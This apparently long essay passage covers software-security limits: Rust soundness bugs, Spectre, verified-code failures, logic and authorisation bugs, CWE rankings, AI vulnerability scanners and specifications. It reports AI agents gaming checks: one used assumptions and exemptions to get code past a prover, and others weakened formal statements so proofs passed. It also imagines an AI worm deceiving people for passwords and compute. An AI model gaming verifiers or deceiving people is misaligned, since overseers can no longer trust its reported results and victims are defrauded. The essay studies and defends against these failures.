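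Contributors found an even older hole in October 2026. A Rust type can require its data to last for the program's whole run. The bug report by jsnell, *struct's lifetime requirements can be bypassed via covariant field assignment*, shows that the compiler doesn't always enforce this, so a program can store a short-lived reference in such a type and use it after the data it points to is gone. Owen (2026), in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*, reports that a variant of the program works in versions as old as Rust 1.4, from 2015.

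### Unsafe code in Rust's standard library

Rust's standard library contains thousands of unsafe functions, and nearly every Rust program uses some of the safe functions built on them. Microsoft's FORGE Lab searched the library with an AI vulnerability scanner and found cases where entirely safe code could cause a memory error. The compiler had worked correctly, but the library's programmers had assured it of something that wasn't always true. Bae sorts the mistakes into three patterns, according to what the unsafe code wrongly relied on.

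Some unsafe Rust code was correct only if the other code it called did not panic. A Rust program panics when it hits a serious error, such as a failed bounds check, and it normally runs clean-up code before it stops. Unsafe code often breaks an invariant and restores it a few lines later. Suppose a library function frees the captions in a list one at a time, calls a programmer-supplied function after each one, and corrects the list's length only at the end. If the supplied function panics halfway through, the clean-up code will use the old length and free some captions a second time. Joe-E avoids a similar problem by letting no code run after a serious error.

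Other library code trusted functions that its users write. For example, a sorting function calls the programmer's own comparison to determine which of two captions comes first. A faulty comparison might put each caption before the other. A badly sorted list is then acceptable, but Rust's guarantee forbids an out-of-bounds read, because the comparison contains no unsafe code.

The remaining mistakes involved trusting the underlying system. Suppose the library calls the operating system to read part of a file into a 100-byte buffer, and the call returns a count of 120 bytes. If the library uses that count without checking it, it will treat 20 bytes of unrelated memory as part of the file.

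Bae thinks mistakes about panics and supplied functions are familiar but still hard to avoid, and that new tools have made it feasible to find mistakes about the underlying system.

### Spectre

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit how processors save time. When a program reaches a comparison, the processor often guesses the result and runs the next instructions before it knows whether it guessed right. If it guessed wrong, it discards that work and takes the other path.

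In the photo company's Rust decoder, the processor might start copying the caption's 64 bytes before it has finished comparing 64 with 5. It then discards the copy, and the program reports an error, as Rust's rules require. However, the discarded instructions may have changed which data is in the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor. Someone who can time later reads may be able to work out what the discarded instructions read.

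Spectre affected programs that had no bug in the ordinary sense. Their bounds checks were correct, and so was any proof that their results never depended on memory outside the buffer. But Rust, WebAssembly and most verified software were designed for a processor that runs one instruction after another and leaves no trace of wrong guesses about which instructions to run next.

Spectre is most dangerous when hostile code runs in the same process as a secret, because that code can influence the processor's guesses and measure how long reads take. Browsers relied on JavaScript's memory safety to keep websites apart within a process. After Spectre, their developers made clocks less precise and moved different sites into separate processes. In 2019, engineers working on Chrome's JavaScript engine concluded that a language's rules alone could no longer keep secrets from hostile code in the same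 process.

Masking an address protects against Spectre better than comparing it with a limit. The processor doesn't predict the result of an AND instruction, so even a read that it later discards stays inside the sandbox's region. But some forms of Spectre make the processor mispredict where a jump will go, which can cause it to skip the masking instructions. The photo company is therefore better off keeping the key in another process, or on another machine if it expects the decoder to be hostile.

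### Bugs around verified code

Proofs can also rest on false assumptions about ordinary software. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues published a study of three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system is hard to test because it runs on several computers that have to agree on their data even when messages go missing or a computer fails.

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in verified systems. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong answers. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. One of the tool bugs could let an incorrect program pass verification when the prover crashed. The researchers found no bugs in the proved protocols, although unverified systems often have protocol bugs.

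*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a similar result for a program on one computer. Its author fuzzed an implementation of the zlib compression format written and proved correct in Lean. The fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports Lean programs while they run. The proofs had assumed that this code worked. The fuzzing also exposed a way to make the program stop responding, which no specification had ruled out.

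These results count both for and against proofs. The proved parts held up, and the bugs were in the connections to unverified code, the specification and the tools, all of which a tester could have listed in advance. A company that uses verified software should therefore spend most of its testing time on those areas. However, a proof of the decoder alone would not cover the photo company's code that receives uploads and passes them to the decoder.

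### Accidents and attacks

The Rust project gave the 11-year-old hole a high priority but not the highest. According to a note that Owen quotes, a bug nobody found in that time "cannot actually be that easy to hit", and exploiting it would take "an intentionally malicious Drop implementation" (`Drop` is the code Rust runs when it frees a value). Kobzol similarly says that the vast majority of memory errors in Rust require the `unsafe` keyword.

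This is a good argument about honest programmers. Suppose one function in ten million happens to trigger a compiler bug. If the photo server has 5,000 functions, the chance that it contains one of these is about

5,000 / 10,000,000 = 1/2,000

which the company can reasonably ignore next to all its other risks. A malicious programmer doesn't write functions at random, though. Somebody who has read the public bug report can write the one function in ten million on purpose, so the bug's rarity in ordinary code offers no protection.

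A language can therefore be excellent at preventing accidents and still be poor at containing hostile code. Android's low count of memory errors in Rust is evidence about accidents, since the programmers were trying to write safe code. It is little evidence of what would happen if Android ran Rust code from strangers and relied on the compiler to contain it.

In most Rust programs, a malicious package doesn't need a compiler bug. The attacker who took over arrayref downloaded and ran a file, which Rust permits. Soundness bugs matter much more if the company bans unsafe code and uses capabilities to keep a stranger's decoder away from files and the network. The decoder's author could then use a compiler bug to forge a reference to the key, and the capability rules would give no protection.

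Linux has similarly restricted eBPF since 2021, when its default settings began letting only privileged users load eBPF programs, partly because hostile programs could help an attacker exploit Spectre. With those settings, an ordinary user can't reach most of the verifier's bugs directly. The verifier then mainly protects administrators from their own mistakes, which is useful but less ambitious than confining an attacker's code.

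AI-written code falls somewhere between code from a well-meaning programmer and code from an attacker. An AI agent may not intend any harm and still try thousands of variations until a checker accepts one. If the checker has a bug, this search is far more likely to hit it than a human programmer is. Philipp's agent did something close to this when it used assumptions and exemptions to get its encryption code past GNATprove. A checker for code produced this way needs to be nearly as robust as one meant to stop an attacker.

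### One checker for many programs

A compiler or verifier with bugs can still be worth using, because one checker serves many programs. Without the eBPF verifier, somebody would have to review every eBPF program separately, and lessons from one program would help little in reviewing the next. When developers fix a rule in the verifier, the fix applies to every program loaded afterwards. Researchers also have more reason to spend months on a checker that protects millions of computers than on a single company's decoder.

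People can prove a checker correct if it is small enough. In 2012, Greg Morrisett and colleagues did this with RockSalt, a replacement for the checker in Google's Native Client. They wrote a formal description of a large part of the x86 instruction set and a short description of which instructions the sandbox allows. They generated most of the checker from the second description and proved that any program it accepts stays inside its sandbox. The checker had fewer than a hundred lines of hand-written code and ran faster than Google's. They tested the x86 description by comparing its predictions with a real processor's behavior on millions of instructions.

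RockSalt almost completely eliminates bugs in the checker, but its proof still depends on assumptions about the machine that may be false. Its model of x86 covers what each instruction does to the registers and memory, but not what a processor leaves in its cache after speculating incorrectly. The proof therefore remained valid when researchers disclosed Spectre six years later, even though a program that RockSalt accepted could have leaked data from outside the sandbox.

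A large checker that keeps changing is also much harder to prove correct. RockSalt only checks for permitted instructions and jumps, whereas the eBPF verifier tracks ranges, known bits, pointers and, increasingly, relations between registers. The CBMC proofs cover four operations on ranges, and most of the verifier has no proof. The Rust compiler is larger still. Its developers are redesigning parts of the type checker to remove classes of soundness bug, but a stricter compiler may reject existing programs that people depend on.

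Yu suggests moving eBPF's analysis out of the kernel and having it supply a certificate that the kernel checks. This is proof-carrying code, and Keel already provides a proved checker for a limited form of it. Anthropic's work on AI-written proofs also makes verifying the larger checkers more realistic, although someone would still have to state precisely what Rust or eBPF guarantees.

Until then, the obvious precaution is to use more than one barrier. If the photo company runs its Rust decoder in a separate process, a hostile decoder has to get past the compiler and also escape the process. This is very effective against accidental failures. If each barrier fails independently once in 2,000 cases, both fail together once in four million.

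An attacker can look for a flaw in each barrier separately, so the costs of breaking them add up instead of multiplying. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that OpenAI's agents built working exploits for 948 distinct flaws that give a program full control of a Linux machine, at an average cost of about $1,280 each. A second barrier adds little protection if breaking it costs only another $1,280. The company's system-call filter should raise that cost considerably, since it keeps the decoder away from most of the kernel's code.

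The choice therefore depends on who wrote the decoder. If programmers the company trusts wrote it, safe Rust makes memory errors a minor concern, and a process sandbox contains most of the remaining risk. If a stranger wrote it, the company should run it on a machine that never holds the key rather than rely on the Rust compiler to contain it.

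## Flaws that break no rule and the review they still need

Running a stranger's decoder on a separate machine protects the key, but an attacker doesn't need the key if the photo service lets anyone open private albums. Suppose the album page checks that each visitor has permission to see the album. A programmer later adds a feed of recent changes for other software to fetch, and forgets the check. Anyone who guesses an album's number can then read its captions. The feed is written in safe Rust, the request is well formed, and the server reads only data it needs for its job.

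A flaw like this, in which a program breaks its intended rules without crashing or corrupting memory, is called a logic bug. GCVE's *CWE-862 Missing Authorization* lists a case from August 2026 in Weblate, a web tool for translating software. Weblate's feeds skipped the permission checks it used elsewhere, so unauthorised users could read private change histories. Drescher (2026), in *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?*, says that the rise of memory-safe languages is shifting attention to logic bugs.

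Hellerstein's *No Room for Bugs* (2026) distinguishes universal properties, such as memory safety, from arbitrary properties, such as "every voter can only vote once", which belong to one program. A language can enforce a universal property in every program its compiler accepts. But Rust's designers can't know who may see album 7, so someone at the photo company has to write that rule down before any tool can check it.

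### Harmful actions that the system permits

A program can also follow a written rule that is wrong. Suppose the company's rule is that anyone with a signed link may open the album. An owner sends a link to a partner, the couple separates, and the owner removes the partner from the album's guest list. The link still works, and one could prove that the server follows the rule. Whether this is a flaw depends on what customers think "remove" means, which can't be determined from the code.

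Trusted staff can do harm with the access their work requires. The engineer who maintains the link-signing program could add a few lines that sign links for a friend. Those lines would use only the capabilities the program already has. If the engineer can also edit the specification, they can add an exception for the friend in the same update, and the proof will still succeed.

A second person can review each change, but reviewers can easily miss something in a large one. Rank One Labs' *Agent Refactor Reporting* describes how a small company tested this with AI agents. The company gave them a finished reorganisation of its own code with one check missing, along with a log that presented the work as complete. When the code had only moved to new files, and the log showed the old and new versions side by side, the agents restored the check in 36 of 36 sessions. In a rewrite of 2,782 lines,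 they restored it in 8 of 74. The test involved omissions in one company's code, not sabotage, but a dishonest engineer could use a large rewrite in the same way. A hidden test failed until the agent restored the check, so a written rule would have caught what most of the agents missed.

Customers can be deceived too. One might receive an email that seems to come from the photo service, follow its link to a copy of the login page, and type in a password. When the attacker uses that password, the real server correctly shows the albums. Cross-site request forgery doesn't require the password. A malicious web page makes the customer's browser, which is already logged in to the photo site, send a request to make an album public.

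The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) points out in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs* that this kind of deception could spread without any software bugs. He imagines an AI worm that persuades people to hand over passwords and card details, uses these to get more computing power, and copies itself there to deceive more people.

### What the vulnerability lists count

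MITRE, a US non-profit, publishes an annual ranking of software weaknesses called the CWE Top 25. The ranking is based on how many published vulnerabilities each weakness caused and their average severity. CISA's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) announced the latest edition in December 2025. That edition covers 39,080 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed*.

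CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also catalogues vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* applies the same ranking method to 182 of them. The table groups the top ten weaknesses in each ranking.

| Kind of weakness | All published flaws | Known exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | Out-of-bounds write (5th), use after free (7th), out-of-bounds read (8th) | Use after free (2nd), out-of-bounds write (3rd), heap overflow (9th) |
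| Data treated as code or commands | Cross-site scripting (1st), SQL injection (2nd), system command injection (9th), code injection (10th) | System command injection (1st), code injection (7th), cross-site scripting (10th) |
| Missing or bypassed access checks | Missing authorisation (4th) | Missing authentication (4th), authentication bypass (8th) |
| Other | Cross-site request forgery (3rd), path traversal (6th) | Unsafe rebuilding of objects from data (5th), path traversal (6th) |

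Memory-safe languages, typed queries or narrow capabilities can prevent most of these weaknesses. Only about two in ten depend mainly on who should be allowed to do what, if cross-site request forgery counts as one. However, missing authorisation rose five places in a year, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities*, and GCVE lists 18,957 vulnerabilities with that label.

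*CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 41.5% of the exploited flaws in CISA's review belonged to categories that experts had called "unforgivable" nearly two decades earlier, because they are well understood and easy to avoid. But access control is still a problem, and *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists it among five kinds of error that keep recurring in real attacks.

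Two in ten is a share of the entries in a ranking, not of the flaws. MITRE's ten exploited weaknesses account for 104 labels on the 182 vulnerabilities. At least 78 of the vulnerabilities, or 43%, therefore fall outside the ten, and more do if any vulnerability has two of these labels. The labels are also unreliable. MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* says its staff took labels from the organisations that issued the records, or from public sources, without checking them independently. Oligo Security, a vendor, reports that the most common label in the whole exploited catalogue is "improper input validation", which could describe almost any flaw.

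Missing authorisation ranks fourth among published flaws but is absent from the exploited top ten. Attackers may exploit it less often, but those attacks are also harder to spot. CISA lists a vulnerability as exploited only after confirming that someone has exploited it, and MITRE notes that attacks on permission checks can be hard to detect without knowledge of the particular application. For example, a stranger who fetches the feed of album 7 leaves much the same entry in the photo server's log as a friend of the owner would.

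The lists also mostly cover products that many organisations install. If the photo company forgets a permission check on its own website, it usually fixes the check without publishing a vulnerability, because nobody else runs that code. It has no reason to publish one for a fake login page or a dishonest engineer either. The share of harm from such causes is therefore unknown, but probably well above what the rankings suggest.

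### Saxe's two arguments

Saxe argues that even a superintelligent AI could not simply fix every security bug, for two reasons. The first is that neither programs nor their specifications ever capture exactly what people want. Suppose only doctors who are US citizens may see certain medical records, but the program also lets in nurse practitioners who are citizens. If the rule appears nowhere in the code, an AI that reads only the code can't tell whether this is a mistake. The hospital may not have decided what the rule should be.

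Missing context also makes it hard to judge how serious a flaw is. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a flaw in the storage software MinIO that Anthropic's Mythos model rated critical. An outside security firm rated it high, and MinIO settled on medium, because an attacker would need to have a powerful login token already and could only read data. Of the model's ratings for 27 flaws, 14 were wrong, and 13 of those were too high.

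This argument shows a limit on what an AI can learn from code alone. The AI could still ask the hospital, and one question would settle the nurse practitioner case. It is harder to know which of thousands of details to ask about, and whether the person who answers has thought the matter through.

Saxe's second argument is that modern programs belong to larger systems that run across many organisations, which don't share their code. Nobody can see the whole system, so verifying it takes simplifications that can be dangerous. For example, the photo company might let customers sign in through their email provider and rely on the provider to confirm that a visitor owns a certain address. If the provider gives abandoned addresses to new customers, one of them could open the previous owner's albums, even if both companies' programs follow their specifications perfectly.

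Saxe illustrates the problem with a program that downloads data from trusted websites and runs it. A proof shows that running the data can't reveal secrets, as long as the data is safe. If an attacker has taken over one of those sites, the proof is still valid but its assumption is false. The program's designers could have demanded a better guarantee, such as a sandbox that limits what the data can do whether or not it is safe, just as the length check on a caption covers every possible file. A company doesn't need to see its partners' code if its guarantee holds for anything they might send.

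That approach doesn't work for the email provider, because the photo server can't check who owns an address. The company could ask customers for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to their phone, but then it would depend on the phone company. Saxe's second argument is therefore strongest for facts about the outside world that a program can't verify.

### Cheap proofs of the wrong statement

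AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but someone still has to decide what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and modelling programs accurately. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with both, but their examples support the argument.

A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from certain definitions, but not that those definitions describe the real program. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers. Claude returned essentially a textbook description of the method Etcd uses, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the code.

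The theorem can also say something useless. In another example from Tolmach and Klaus, researchers gave an AI tool a deliberately false statement to formalise:

if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51

The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The tool wrote the statement for whole numbers *x*, but no whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5. A claim about every *x* that meets an impossible condition is automatically true, so the statement now had a valid proof even though its value was wrong. The photo company would have the same problem if its specification required the server to protect every private album whose owner has no account. Every album's owner has an account, so the proof would not guarantee protection for any album.

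An AI agent that gets credit for finished proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement in this way. Tolmach and Klaus cite one agent whose formal statements passed the computer's checks 89.5% of the time but matched the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time. In another study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications. Even a specification written in good faith can leave out something important, as Philipp's did when it omitted the order in which the SSH software should combine its data.

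A verifier will accept code that matches a wrong specification, but a language model acting as reviewer may notice that nobody is likely to have wanted what the code does, as a reader pointed out in a comment on LWN (2026), a Linux news site. An AI that has read thousands of photo sites would probably find it odd that the guest list doesn't affect old links. It would then have to ask whether the company intended this.

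### Rules about what is allowed

If a specification were as long and detailed as the program, reviewing it would save nobody any work. But it can be much shorter. Microsoft's descriptions of network messages, for example, are a fifth as long as the C code that EverParse generates from them. The rule against reading past the end of a buffer is shorter still, and every program can use it. The photo company could state its main privacy rule in one line:

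if a response to visitor *u* contains data from album *a*, then *a* is public or *u* ∈ readers(*a*)

Here readers(*a*) is the set of people who may see the album. The rule covers the album page, the feed, search results and any page that somebody adds later. The programmers could enforce it in one place by making all code read album data through a single function that checks the visitor's identity against the set. A programmer who adds a feed then can't forget the check, because the function is the only way to get the captions.

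The rule lists what the server may send, so nobody has to list the ways an attacker might try to get an album. It also makes mistakes easier to notice, because a guest the company forgets to add to readers(*a*) will complain. Saltzer and Schroeder made the same point about permissions in general.

Most of the difficulty is now in defining readers(*a*). The company has to decide whether the definition includes someone who still has an old link, a moderator who is investigating a complaint, or the family of a customer who has died. No tool can make these decisions, but one definition is easier to discuss and audit than permission checks scattered over a hundred pages. A dishonest engineer would add an exception there, so the company could require two senior people to approve any change to the definition.

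A short rule leaves a lot out, though. The album rule allows the server to show a public photo together with the photographer's home coordinates, or to show the wrong photo if the visitor has permission to see it. A specification that covers more of what a program should do has to be longer, like the one behind the Signal proofs.

### The benchmark of 21 patched logic bugs

Anthropic describes invariants as the implicit rules that govern how software should work, and many of them are not written down. Its researchers tested how well AI models find logic bugs with and without being told the rule. They used 21 bugs that developers had fixed in the database SQLite, the compression libraries zstd and brotli, and the image library image-png.

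*LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) gives an example of such a bug, though not necessarily one from the benchmark. After a faulty change, SQLite evaluated "0 OR 2" as 2. The answer should be 1, meaning "true", because SQL treats any nonzero number as true. Nothing crashed, so an ordinary fuzzer would not have detected the bug. The tool described in the paper worked out the right answer from the meaning of OR and wrote a test that failed.

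In Anthropic's experiment, each method had three attempts at each of 21 bugs. Without hints, the model Mythos 5 found 11 by reading the code and eight by trying to write an informal proof that the code was correct. Antipov reports that when the model received the rule that each bug had broken, it found all 21 through proofs and 20 through code review. Symbolic execution, which explores a program's paths while treating its input as unknown, found 13. Fuzzing with checks written by the model found one.

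The hints make these results look better than a company could expect for its own code. Someone had to know about a bug before they could write a hint naming the rule it broke. SQLite has a vast number of rules, so naming the broken one shows the model where to look as well as what to check. A developer who wrote down invariants in advance might leave that rule out or state it too vaguely to help. A fairer test would have developers write their invariants first, then count how many bugs found later broke one of them.

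The experiment is better evidence for the value of a precise rule than for that of proofs. With the hint, code review found nine more bugs and ended up only one behind proofs. Without hints, code review led by three, but with 21 bugs in total, that lead could easily be chance.

Without hints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, while the newer models Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 found 13 and 15. Antipov notes that newer models have memorized some of the old bugs, which may explain part of the improvement.

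Bugs outside the benchmark are less open to that objection. According to Faisal, the runs found 316 of these, of which 189 were already known or fixed. Anthropic is reporting the remaining 127. Code review also found a new flaw in a macOS helper program that the Finder uses to manage files with full system privileges. Any user of the computer could exploit the flaw to take ownership of system files and then gain full control. Antipov points out that Apple's hardware memory protections don't stop this attack, since it never corrupts memory.

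There is also some evidence that rules help even when people write them without knowing the bugs in advance. Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, reports that formal verification found bugs that leading AI models had missed in its trials. Its engineers had a strong reason to specify the software carefully, because nobody can reverse a fraudulent blockchain payment.

### Three models and 121 potential issues

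Without a rule to check, it is hard to know when a review is finished. Saxe repeats the security researcher Halvar Flake's comparison of bug hunting to fishing in a murky lake, where an angler who stops catching fish may have emptied the lake or may need a different rod.

Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the security vendor Echo had three AI models, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, search three widely used open-source projects for vulnerabilities with the same tools. They produced 446 findings, which Echo cut to 121 distinct potential issues by removing duplicates, false alarms and code that an attacker couldn't reach. Only one of these issues was found by all three models. Another 20 were found by two models, and the remaining 100 by just one.

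Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some twice, and the same idea gives a rough estimate here. Suppose there are *N* issues in all, and each model independently finds any given issue with probability *p*. The expected number of issues that exactly two models find is 3*Np*²(1 − *p*), with similar formulas for the other cases. Setting *N* to 296 and *p* to 0.161 fits Echo's results almost exactly:

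| Models that found the issue | Echo's count | Expected with *N* = 296 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 20 | 19 |
| One | 100 | 101 |
| None | Unknown | 175 |

On these assumptions, the models together missed more issues than they found. The true number missed could be quite different. Some issues are harder to find than others, which usually means that more remain hidden than estimated. If the models tend to search in different places, the low overlap makes the estimate too high. Mythos also found more than the other two, so using a single value of *p* is a simplification.

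Echo's researchers conclude that a defender using one model may never find a flaw that an attacker finds with another. That is plausible, but two runs of the same model might also find different flaws. If they do, the low overlap would be due more to how incomplete any single search is than to differences between the models.

Many of the findings were also minor. The models rated 45% of the 121 issues high or critical, but only 26% kept such a rating after testing. The models' ratings differed most on one issue, which GLM-5.3 rated critical and Mythos rated high. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't count it as a vulnerability, because the software's documentation describes the behaviour. Echo rated it low after testing.

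Smith (2026), in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, describes a flaw that lets 512 bytes of input crash a service that adds files to an archive. The archive library already recognises that bad input and treats it as a warning almost everywhere. Like the feed without a permission check, this flaw is an exception to a rule that the programmers already followed elsewhere. They could have found it by stating the rule and checking every place where it applies.

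During a review, a reviewer can write down the rules that the code relies on. If an AI reviewer decides that a function is safe because its callers never pass it a negative number, it can add that condition to the code as an automatic check, and a fuzzer can try to violate it. Even if the reviewer missed other problems, the next reviewer starts with a rule that tools can test after every change.

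### Do invariants require imagining an attacker?

Many useful rules come from knowing what software is for. Someone who has never thought about election fraud can still say that each voter gets one vote. The answer to "0 OR 2" follows from the meaning of OR, and the album rule from the meaning of "private".

AI systems can work out some of these rules too. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) describes an agent that infers what should be true of a piece of code, then tests the code on many inputs. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, which are among the most widely used Python packages. A typical rule is that decompressing a compressed file should return the original, which people can think of without imagining an attacker.

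Purpose alone is a poor guide to leaks through side effects. When a visitor opens a private album, the photo server compares the 32-byte signature in the link with the correct one. Suppose it compares them byte by byte and stops at the first difference. It accepts a link only if the signature is correct, as the specification requires. But a link with the right first byte takes very slightly longer to reject. An attacker can try all 256 values for the first byte, keep the slowest, and move on to the second. Forging a signature then takes at most

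32 × 256 = 8,192

guesses instead of up to 2^256. Over a network, the attacker would have to repeat each guess many times to average out random delays, but even a thousand repetitions would make only about eight million requests.

Cryptographers took timing leaks much more seriously after 1996, when Paul Kocher showed that measuring how long a computer takes to use a secret key can reveal the key. They now write sensitive code so that neither the path through the program nor the memory addresses it uses depend on secrets. For the signature, this means comparing all 32 bytes every time. The rule is short, tools can check it, and programmers can follow it without knowing how the attack works. But someone had to discover the attack first, and Spectre later showed that the rule also had to cover instructions that the processor runs by mistake and discards.

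Timing is harder to specify than input because a designer can cover every input without predicting any of them, as the caption rule does, but can't do the same for everything an outsider might observe. A proof that a program keeps a secret has to list what outsiders can see, such as the program's replies and running time. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who can measure something else, such as the processor's power use.

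Rules about people often come from experience with attackers too. Companies require two people to approve a change because one of them might be dishonest. Passkeys, which replace passwords with a key stored on the customer's device, came from long experience with fake login pages. The browser uses a passkey only on the site that created it, so a fake page gets nothing even if it fools the customer. But a customer can still be persuaded to add the attacker to an album's guest list.

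Outsiders can also learn more as their tools improve. The photo company can remove the home coordinates from every upload, but an AI model can sometimes use the buildings in the background to work out where someone took a photo.
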